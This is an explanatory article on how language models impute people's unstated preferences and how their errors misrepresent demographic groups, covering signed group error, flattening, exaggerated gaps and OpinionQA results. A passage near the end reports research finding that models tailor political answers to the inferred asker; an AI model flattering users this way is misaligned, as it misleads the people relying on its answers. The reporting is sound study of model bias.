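# Detecting demographic groups that language models misrepresent when they fill in people's preferences

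## How language models fill in preferences that people did not state

Preference imputation means filling in a person's unstated preferences with a model's predictions. Statisticians have long done this for gaps in survey and voting data. More recently, researchers and companies have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model takes a description of a person and predicts how that person would have answered. The predicted answer can then count in a poll, vote, budget or negotiation.

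A wrong guess about one person hardly matters in a large poll, but if a model makes the same mistake about most members of a political, age, religious or national group, the result can harm that group. Its members may never find out, because nobody asked them what they preferred.

### Why anyone imputes preferences

Most people affected by a collective decision never get a say in it, and pollsters find them increasingly hard to reach. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by the Harvard Ash Center, 36% of the people Pew phoned in 1997 responded, but only 6% did by 2018. Pew also surveys a standing panel of randomly selected US adults. In February 2026, 87% of the panelists in one sample responded (5,119 of 5,854), but Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3% because that figure also counts people who never joined the panel or who dropped out. Some companies now ask an AI system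 what the public thinks instead of surveying people, a practice that Pew notes is sometimes called "silicon sampling".

Even willing people answer few of the possible questions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs. The volunteers made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each, so the average volunteer left more than 98% of the pairs unanswered.

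Ignoring missing preferences can also make decisions less fair. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studied groups that vote repeatedly on new matters, and found that absences spread influence less evenly and left some voters waiting longer for a decision they liked. In the best case for imputation, where software trained on each absent voter's preferences voted in that person's place, the fairness measures typically returned to about their full-turnout levels. Shah and colleagues also review older statistical methods, such as giving an abstainer the vote of people who match them on relevant traits, and warn that demographic similarity may not predict votes reliably. A language model that knows only a person's demographic traits faces the same difficulty.

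### From a description to an outcome

The steps are much the same for any decision. Someone writes a prompt (the text given to the model) that contains a description of a person and a question. The model returns an imputed answer, such as a vote or a rating. An aggregation rule, a fixed procedure such as majority vote, then combines the imputed answers for many people into an outcome.

The simplest case is a simulated election, in which a language model fills in each person's vote. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used survey data from nearly 11,000 Americans who had reported how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020. They gave two language models each person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, asked how that person would vote, and added up the answers by group.

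In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents to write at length about abortion policy and to rate how well five sample statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They wanted to produce five new statements that would represent the whole group. Nobody had rated the new statements, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict each participant's ratings from what that person had written and how they had rated the samples. Each prediction was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. If the model gave 3 and 4 even chances, the prediction was 3.5. Such a prediction is an imputed utility, a model's estimate of how much a person would value an option.

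The rule then builds the list one statement at a time. It looks for a statement that a group of twenty participants would all rate highly, assigns it to the twenty with the highest imputed utilities, sets those people aside and repeats the process with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that, with perfect predictions, no fifth of the participants would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while each rating their assigned statement below it. A 2025 sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, allows for prediction errors. It shows that if each imputed utility can be off by some amount, no procedure can keep the shortfall in representation below twice that amount in the worst case. In the original trial, a new sample of 100 people read the five statements, and 84 said that the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

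### Persona prompts, digital twins and fine-tuned models

The amount of information a model receives about a person varies widely. A persona prompt describes a person, often only by demographic traits, and asks the model to answer as that person. Qi and colleagues used persona prompts to create their imitation voters. A digital twin is a model that answers as one real person, using detailed information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins whose prompts each contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

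Unlike a persona prompt or a twin's long prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train the model further on real people's answers, which adjusts its internal parameters. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices and demographic traits of half the Brazilian volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These models are small and several generations old. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write the criticism that a particular participant would make of a draft group statement. They judged these stand-ins partly by whether the group reached an equivalent outcome, and intended them for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

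Papers use these labels inconsistently. Gudiño-Rosero calls the fine-tuned Brazilian models digital twins, although their only input about each new person is a short list of traits.

Surprisingly, digital twins did not easily beat persona prompts in tests by Peng and colleagues, which covered 164 outcomes across 19 studies. They calculated accuracy by dividing the average distance between the imputed and real answers by the range of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from one.

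| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No description at all | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra information somewhat improves the correlation, which measures whether the model can tell who will answer higher than whom, but 0.197 is still low. Twins do better in other results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a score of 0.83 for twins with interview transcripts, against 0.74 for demographics alone, on the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire. These scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they are not directly comparable with the table. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interviews are not public, which makes it hard to know how much of the test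 the interviews had already covered.

A model can get a decent accuracy score without capturing anything about individuals, because giving everyone the population's average answer will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found roughly this pattern on personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers.

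### Utilities, fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

A majority vote between two options requires only each person's favourite, but other rules also depend on how much people value each option, which economists express as a number called utility. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers carries meaning, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences matter too. Bargaining requires cardinal utilities, whereas the procedure of Fish and colleagues uses only the order of the ratings. Their model put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time.

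In a bargain, a party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, among agreements that leave no party below its fallback. For two parties with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ and fallbacks $d_1$ and $d_2$, this product is $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$.

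Suppose two districts, North and South, must agree on one of three plans for a shared park. If they don't agree, North gets a utility of 2 and South gets 1.

| Plan | North's utility | South's utility | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The solution is plan B. If a model imputes South's utilities and gives plan B a 2.5 instead of a 4, South's ranking of the plans is still correct, but the product for B drops to 4 × 1.5 = 6 and plan A wins. South loses half of its utility because of an error that checking the rankings would not catch.

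The main alternative to the product is the plain sum of utilities, which would have picked plan A from the start (11 against 10 and 9). *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the two rules, multiplying the benefits without first subtracting a fallback. In one of its scenarios, a proposal saves two groups $101 each per medical visit and a third group $1, while another saves all three groups $51 each. The first proposal has the higher sum, but the second has the higher product. Where the rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the product's choice.

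### What stands in for the truth

Researchers cannot directly observe how much a person values a park, but they can withhold some of people's real answers from the model and have the model predict them. They then compare these predicted, or imputed, answers with the real ones, called reference answers. Qi and colleagues use the votes that people reported as reference answers. Fish and colleagues hid one of each participant's five ratings and predicted it from the other four. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

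Studies differ in what they hold back from the model. Gudiño-Rosero held back whole people, which tests whether a model can predict the preferences of people it has not seen before. Fish and colleagues gave the model material on each person and held back that person's answer to a question. Doing well on one of these tests does not show that a model would do well on the other.

Language models add a complication because they are trained on much of the internet, including published polls. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their publisher, Verasight, is a survey company and has a stake in whether AI can replace respondents. Peng and colleagues dealt with the overlap with published polls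 by inviting the same people back for entirely new studies.

People also answer the same question differently at different times, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that an earlier test of the same 500-question twins found 71.7% accuracy. That was 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched them about 82% of the time.

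Reference answers tend to be missing where researchers are most tempted to impute preferences. Qi and colleagues list estimating abstainers' preferences as one use of imitation voters, but they had to leave non-voters, who have no votes to compare with, out of their own test. Fish and colleagues had no real ratings from the original participants for any of the newly written statements. Anyone who relies on imputed answers in such cases is assuming that the model's errors for people who did not answer resemble its errors for people who did.

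### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose a council wants to know how its 400 residents over 65 would rate a new bus route from 0 to 10. Their true average is 6, and the council funds any route that averages at least 5.5. A model fills in the ratings and is typically off by 2 points for each person, too high as often as too low, and the errors are independent. These errors mostly cancel in the average, which is typically off by 2 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.1 points, so the council funds the route.

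Now suppose that the model also rates the route one point too low for every older resident. The average comes out near 5 and the route fails. Adding people does not help, because the one-point error would remain even with 400,000 of them. The error would also be easy to miss in a check of individual accuracy, because the typical error per person (the root mean square) rises only from 2 points to about 2.2.

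Random mistakes cancel out less fully when the answers are yes or no. In a group that splits 60 to 40, flipping a random fifth of the answers gives a split of about 56 to 44, so even mistakes that favour neither answer make the group look more evenly divided.

In practice, imputed answers share a good deal of error. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people. Their studies had around 700 participants each, so the twins' average should have been far more accurate if their errors had been independent.

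Qi and colleagues note that asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes the randomness in its replies but does not correct a mistake it makes every time. In their simulated elections, the models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly but missed some groups' vote shares by 10 percentage points or more.

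## What it means for a group to be misrepresented

A model can predict individuals well and still make a large error about one group. In an invented example, ten residents of a town and ten of a nearby village each say yes or no to a shared swimming pool.

| Residents | Real answer | Imputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in the town | yes | yes |
| 1 in the town | no | yes |
| 2 in the town | no | no |
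| 4 in the village | yes | yes |
| 2 in the village | yes | no |
| 4 in the village | no | no |

The model is right about 17 of the 20 people, or 85%. It puts overall support at 60%, only 5 points below the real figure of 65%. In the village, however, it puts support at 40% when the real figure is 60%, which turns a majority for the pool into a majority against it. The overall figure hides most of this error because the model overestimates support in the town.

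### Accuracy, signed error and worst-group error

A group's individual accuracy is the share of its members whose answers the model gets right, here 90% in the town and 80% in the village. Lower accuracy doesn't show whether the model's estimate of the group's average is wrong, or in which direction.

The signed group error answers that. Write $y_i$ for a person's reference answer and $\hat y_i$ for the imputed one, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ members, the error is

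$$e_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}(\hat y_i-y_i).$$

It is +10 percentage points in the town and −20 in the village.

Two groups can have equal accuracy but different signed errors, so comparing accuracy alone can miss a difference in how the model treats them. Suppose the model makes one more mistake and imputes a no to a town resident who said yes. Accuracy is now 80% in both places. The town's two mistakes cancel out, so its signed error is zero, while the village's is still −20 points.

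The worst-group error, $\max_g |e_g|$, is the largest absolute signed error among the groups examined. Here it is 20 points. It depends on how finely the groups divide the population. Splitting the village by age could raise the worst-group error but cannot lower it, because a group's error is the weighted average of its parts' errors.

### Exaggerated gaps and flattened groups

Gap amplification is the imputed difference between two groups' averages divided by the real one:

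$$\frac{\bar{\hat y}_A-\bar{\hat y}_B}{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}.$$

In the table, a real gap of 10 points becomes an imputed gap of 40, so the ratio is 4. The imputed gap equals the real gap plus $e_A-e_B$, so a model that overstates support by 20 points in both groups still gets the gap right. A negative ratio means that the model reverses which group has more support. The ratio is of little use when the real gap is close to zero.

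Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured support for environmentally friendly consumption among 500 US partisans on a scale from 1 to 5, and had GPT-4o answer as a typical member of each party. Republicans averaged 3.73, while GPT-4o's answers as a Republican scored 3.08. Democrats averaged 4.15, while its answers as a Democrat scored 4.58. GPT-4o understated Republicans' support and overstated Democrats', making the gap between the parties about 3.5 times its real size.

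Flattening occurs when the imputed answers within a group vary less than the real ones, so that the ratio of the imputed standard deviation to the real one is below 1. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models pull answers towards the middle of the scale, which comparisons based on correlation do not reveal. If a model halved the distance of everyone's answer from the midpoint, the imputed answers would still correlate perfectly with the real ones.

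A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models persona prompts that included party and ideology and compared the answers with US surveys. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the real one. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested, so the problem is not limited to small models. However, that model answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

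### Why identical answers are the wrong standard

In hiring or lending, fairness often means that a person's group should make no difference to the decision. Preference imputation differs because it aims to find out what people want, and groups do want different things. If 80% of the town and 30% of the village want the pool, the best single figure for both is 55%, which is 25 points off in each place. In general, a single estimate for two groups must be off by at least half the real gap for at least one of them. A model should instead equalise the signed error, which should be close to zero for every group. A model that exaggerates the difference between groups also fails this test.

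Much work on fairness in language models has used the other standard. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring group differences. It introduced 16,000 new questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. One score measures how often a model recognises a difference that exists, and another measures how often the distinctions it draws are warranted. More capable models did better on the second score but not on the first. Models did worse when told to be unbiased. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

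*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that models may have the relevant knowledge but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Prompting them to identify the differences before deciding improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. Neither paper covers imputed preferences, so they don't show how large the distortion is there.

### Whether models answer as outsiders would

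The best-known study of misrepresented groups is *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 people who held it answered questions as themselves, and 100 people who did not hold it answered as they thought a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave 100 replies per identity to the same questions. All the replies were free text, and the researchers compared them using six measures of similarity.

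In the study, a "misportrayal" is a reply that is closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the members' own answers. For a question about what it is like to have a given identity in American society, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The replies were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the counts were 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person. In one reply about immigration, a model answering as a visually impaired person wrote that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was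 offensive or to reword it positively.

Flattening was more widespread. All four models gave less varied replies than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted replies into five answer options, the two GPT models tended to use only three of them across 100 replies. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes replies more random, turned the replies into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

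Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace misportrayal to the text that models learn from. They argue that online text rarely states its author's race, age or disability, so a model has little chance to connect a group with what its members write. Names do appear beside people's writing, and one of their experiments is consistent with this explanation. Replies were often closer to those of real Black participants when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", though names helped less with White personas.

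The argument also depends on outsiders writing much of the text that mentions a group. That is plausible for people with impaired vision, whom others often discuss, and for White people, who seldom remark on their own race. But the paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure it.

Misrepresentation also requires that a group's members and outsiders answer differently, since otherwise it would hardly matter whose answers a model resembles. In many cases, tests found no significant difference between them. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups that models misportray most.

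A model's reply can be closer to outsiders' answers without repeating what outsiders believe. The models exaggerated the differences between identities more than the human imitators did. Lira Luttges and colleagues also found that a model's errors differed from outsiders' when they asked partisans to guess the other side's views. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, against 0.61 for the model. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24, against 0.56 for the model. If the model had simply copied outsiders, its errors would have been about as large as theirs in both cases. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) examines another possible cause, that models overstate traits that really are more common in a group. This would make both parties seem more extreme than they are, as happened in the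 partisan study.

The outsider effect also depends on the prompt. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested models on how US partisans see each other. Existing persona methods did not reproduce the difference between members' and outsiders' views, but giving models long, consistent life stories in interview form brought their answers up to 87% closer to those of real people. So the effect looks real for some groups and questions, but it is not universal or unavoidable. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson limit their claim to models trained to predict online text.

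### When the average is right and the minority has vanished

Suppose the ten villagers rate the pool from 0 to 10. Seven give it an 8 and three give it a 1, for an average of 5.9. A model that predicts a 6 for everyone has an average signed error of 0.1, but its predictions show no one opposed to the pool. This would hardly affect a rule that uses only the average. But a rule meant to give every sizeable faction something, like the one Fish and colleagues used to choose statements on abortion, could not identify the opponents from these predictions.

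Checking the overall spread of answers may not reveal the problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, each with 31 attributes such as age, country and personal values. Two models answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. Suchecki and Florès divided the variance of the models' answers into the part that the attributes predict and the rest. The table shows each part as a share of the variance in real people's answers.

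| Source of answers | Predicted by the attributes | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation is nearly normal, but only because it exaggerates the differences between kinds of people, which offsets the missing differences among people of the same kind. The second column shows this variation within groups, including people who disagree with most of their group, and most of it is gone. The imputed answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the answers of the person each persona was based on.

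Adding randomness does not reproduce the dissenters, because a real dissenter usually gives the same answer when asked again a week later. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and added life stories on one model. The personas' answers became only 33% to 59% as stable as those of people questioned twice, ten days apart.

### Which answers go together and which groups are alike

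A model could get the average and spread right for every question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose half of the village wants a pool and half wants a library. If the same people want both, building both pleases half of the village and leaves the rest with nothing. If different people want them, everyone gets something. The averages are identical in the two cases, and only the correlation between the answers tells them apart. With $r_{jk}$ for the real correlation between questions $j$ and $k$, and $\hat r_{jk}$ for the imputed one, a common measure of the total error is

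$$\sqrt{\sum_{j<k}(\hat r_{jk}-r_{jk})^2}.$$

Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in the models' answers as in people's. They then adjusted the answers so that each party's distribution on each question matched survey figures. This removed the exaggerated gap between the parties, and the right number of Republicans now dissented on each question. But the correlations between opinions still differed from people's by much more than two human samples differ from each other.

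A model can match groups' average answers better while matching the correlations between answers less well. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten groups: persona prompts, and versions fine-tuned on posts from online forums for each group. The fine-tuned versions matched the real distribution of answers better for eight of the ten groups. But on how well the pattern of correlations across questions matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.090 and persona prompts scored 0.158. Two random halves of the survey scored 0.999 against each other. The study tested only one small model, and its correlations are between the averages of ten groups, so they measure whether groups that favour one thing also favour another, not whether the same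 individuals favour both.

With many groups, a model can also produce differences of the right size between the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three groups whose real averages are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real and imputed distributions, as a share of the scale. The distance ratio extends gap amplification to many groups by dividing the typical imputed distance between groups by the typical real distance. Structure is a rank correlation that is high when the same pairs of groups are far apart in the real and imputed answers, with negative values counted as zero.

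| Imputed averages | Accuracy | Distance ratio | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.34, 5, 6.66 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 5 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |

All three models reproduce the population's overall distribution exactly, but the first erases the differences between groups, the second exaggerates them, and the third swaps two groups' preferences. Measuring the signed error for each group would reveal all three problems.

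The researchers then tested models on four questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 687 demographic groups from five countries. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.832, but the median structure was only 0.060. Giving every group the same average answer matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations. Noise probably explains some of the low structure, since a group could have as few as 20 respondents and even a perfect model would not reach 1 on structure.

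Da Silva and colleagues gave models traits such as age, education and marital status. Before any extra fine-tuning, the models understated the differences between groups in 43 of 52 combinations and exaggerated them in nine. Bang and colleagues stated each person's party in their prompts and measured the gap between parties, which the models exaggerated throughout. A model may therefore exaggerate the effect of party and understate the effect of other traits.

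## Whose opinions models express when no person is described

A persona prompt often contains little information relevant to the question. For example, it might give only a person's age and region when the question is about a tax on plastic packaging. The model's answer may then stay close to its default, the answer it gives when the prompt describes nobody. Peng and colleagues found that models given no description were almost as accurate as models given 14 demographic traits, which suggests that a short list of traits often changes little.

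When a model uses the same default opinions for everyone, its errors are largest for the groups whose opinions are furthest from the defaults. Knowing whose opinions the defaults resemble therefore helps identify those groups, though the errors can differ when a prompt includes more information about a person.

Models may also fill in the missing parts of a description. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), the people that several models invented were mostly white and mostly centrist or progressive, and none were Muslim or Jewish. The models differed, however, and 43% of the people invented by one small Llama model were conservatives. Inventing people is a different task from predicting their answers, but it gives some idea of what kind of person a model assumes when a prompt leaves out the details.

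### How OpinionQA scores a match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' default answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls on topics such as guns, privacy and family life. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date.

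One of the questions asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The options are A ("a great deal"), B ("a fair amount"), C ("not too much") and D ("not at all"). There is also an option to refuse, which doesn't count toward the score. The researchers read off the probability the model gave to each letter as the next piece of text, instead of having it write an answer. In an illustration by Santurkar and colleagues, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Converting them back to probabilities and rescaling to add up to 100% gives 55% for A, 45% for B and almost nothing for C and D.

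The next step is to compare this distribution with a group's real answers, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. Suppose that 40% of a group chose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. To match the model, the 10% at D must move two steps to B (0.20), the 20% at C must move one step to B (0.20), and 15% must move one step from B to A (0.15). The distance is 0.55. With $N$ options, the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score for a model $m$ and a group $g$ is

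$$1-\frac{W(D_m,D_g)}{N-1}=1-\frac{0.55}{3}\approx 0.82.$$

The researchers averaged this score over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Unlike the signed group error, the score doesn't show the direction of a model's error. It also drops when a model understates how much a group's members differ, even if the average answer is exactly right.

### Which Americans the models resembled

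All 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

The table shows scores for two OpenAI models of the same size. The first, davinci, is a base model, trained only to predict text from the internet. OpenAI also trained the second, text-davinci-003, on human feedback. People wrote or ranked replies, and the model learned to produce replies like the ones they preferred.

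| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Democrats | 0.781 | 0.718 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base model's opinions were closer to those of people with low incomes and little education, while the feedback-trained model's were closer to those of people with high incomes and postgraduate degrees. The difference between the model's distances from the two parties also grew, from 0.012 to 0.039. These differences are small. On a yes-or-no question, 0.039 means the model's split is about 4 percentage points further from one party's than from the other's.

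All the scores are lower for text-davinci-003, mainly because it usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement among them. Filling in missing preferences with these defaults would give everybody the same answer.

The people who gave the feedback may explain part of the shift. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the workers in an earlier OpenAI paper were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They can't confirm the link, because OpenAI has not published who rated replies for the models they tested.

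Their summary lists people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as poorly represented by every model. Their detailed results support this for age: people over 65 had the lowest score, or tied for it, in eight of the nine models. Widowed people also came last or tied in eight, unsurprisingly, since many of them are over 65. Mormons, however, did not have the lowest score among religious groups in any model. Orthodox Christians did in seven, and Hindus or Buddhists in the other two. Few Americans belong to these religions, so random noise in small samples probably lowers their scores somewhat.

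A model's lean also depended on the topic. Although text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall, it was closest to conservatives on religion. A correction based on one topic could therefore make the errors worse on another.

The researchers also tried persona prompts for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Even when they worded each prompt in three ways and kept whichever worked best on each question, most models improved only modestly. The improvements were similar for all groups, so the groups that had started behind mostly stayed behind. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps, scoring 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans.

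### Option order and even splits

All of this assumes that a model's choice of letter reflects the content of the option. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that it often does not. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey, about topics such as sex, income and health insurance. Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, and small models chose it almost every time. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" changed which sex appeared to be the majority in GPT-2's answers.

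To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with its options in many different orders and averaged the answers. The base models' answers were then almost evenly split on every question. The answers of models with further training varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers came closest to those of real people, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

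This matters for the group scores because a model that splits its answers evenly will seem to represent some groups better than others. A model that answers 50–50 to every yes-or-no question scores 0.95 for a group that divides 55 to 45 and 0.60 for a group that divides 90 to 10, although it has no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA polls too. People with low incomes, whom the base models seemed to represent well, gave the most evenly split answers of any income group. People over 65 gave the least evenly split answers of any age group, and widowed people gave the least evenly split answers of any marital status. Three of the largest models were the only exceptions to the pattern when the options were in their original order.

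Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options, using one random order per question. The next table shows how their results changed. Each figure is the first group's score minus the second's.

| Difference in score | davinci, original order | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, original order | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats − Republicans | +0.012 | −0.003 | +0.039 | +0.047 |
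| $100,000 or more − under $30,000 | −0.024 | −0.021 | +0.016 | +0.018 |
| Postgraduate − no high school diploma | −0.026 | −0.026 | +0.032 | +0.039 |
| Aged 18–29 − aged 65 or over | +0.025 | +0.031 | +0.002 | +0.017 |

When the answer options are shuffled, the base model's slight lean towards Democrats disappears, so it was probably an effect of option order. The model still appears close to poorer and less educated people, but so would a model that split its answers evenly across the options, and shuffling cannot rule out that explanation.

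Text-davinci-003's lean towards Democrats is harder to dismiss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift after training on feedback could come from order and labelling effects. But when the options were in random order across 1,498 questions, a preference for one letter should have helped both parties about equally, and the gap grew slightly. The model also usually put nearly all its probability on one option rather than splitting it evenly.

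However, that concentration may explain some of the shift towards richer people. A model that always picks one option will match a group with lopsided answers fairly well, provided it picks the group's favourite. Poorer people's answers are less lopsided, so they would score lower whatever their opinions were. This cannot be the full explanation, because people over 65 have the most lopsided answers of any age group and still came last after shuffling.

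Once the options were shuffled, people over 65 had the lowest score in all nine models, while Orthodox Christians came last in only four. The finding about age therefore holds as a description of the scores, but it is little evidence of how models treat older people. The low scores may occur because older people agree with each other more than younger people do.

For imputation, though, these errors do harm whatever their cause. If a model's default is near 50% and 90% of a group want something, the imputed support is 40 points too low. For a group that divides 55 to 45, it is only 5 points too low. Groups with strong shared preferences therefore lose the most, and they also have the most at stake in having their preferences counted. Likewise, option order may be a nuisance to someone studying a model's opinions, but in an imputed vote it adds support for whichever option the organisers listed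 first. Averaging over several orders removes that error.

Shuffling does not remove the effects of wording. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) had six models rate statements and their negations from −2 (disagreement) to +2 (agreement). The ratings flipped as they should on facts such as the shape of the Earth, but often did not on contested matters. For example, Grok-4.1-fast gave −1 to both the statement that social media has a positive effect on society and its negation. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) add in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models may refuse to answer such questions or give invalid answers, and that their answers can change with the format of the prompt.

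A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models the 30 most partisan questions from Pew's panel. By default, the answers were closer to Democrats' than when the prompt began with a statement from "an ordinary American" or a retiree, but only by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. A partisan cue about the asker moved the answers by 0.47. When asked which answer the person behind an ordinary, unlabelled prompt would prefer, the models picked one typical of Democrats 75% of the time.

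Newer models lean modestly towards Democrats, but this may partly reflect inferences about who is asking, which makes the lean an unreliable guide to imputation errors. For example, a prompt that mentions a conservative think tank could produce different defaults from one that mentions a university, even if both describe the same voter.

### Countries and languages

A model's default answers can also be closer to opinions in some countries than in others. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues collected 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and morals. They used this collection, GlobalOpinionQA, to test one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its default answers were closest to those of people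 in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

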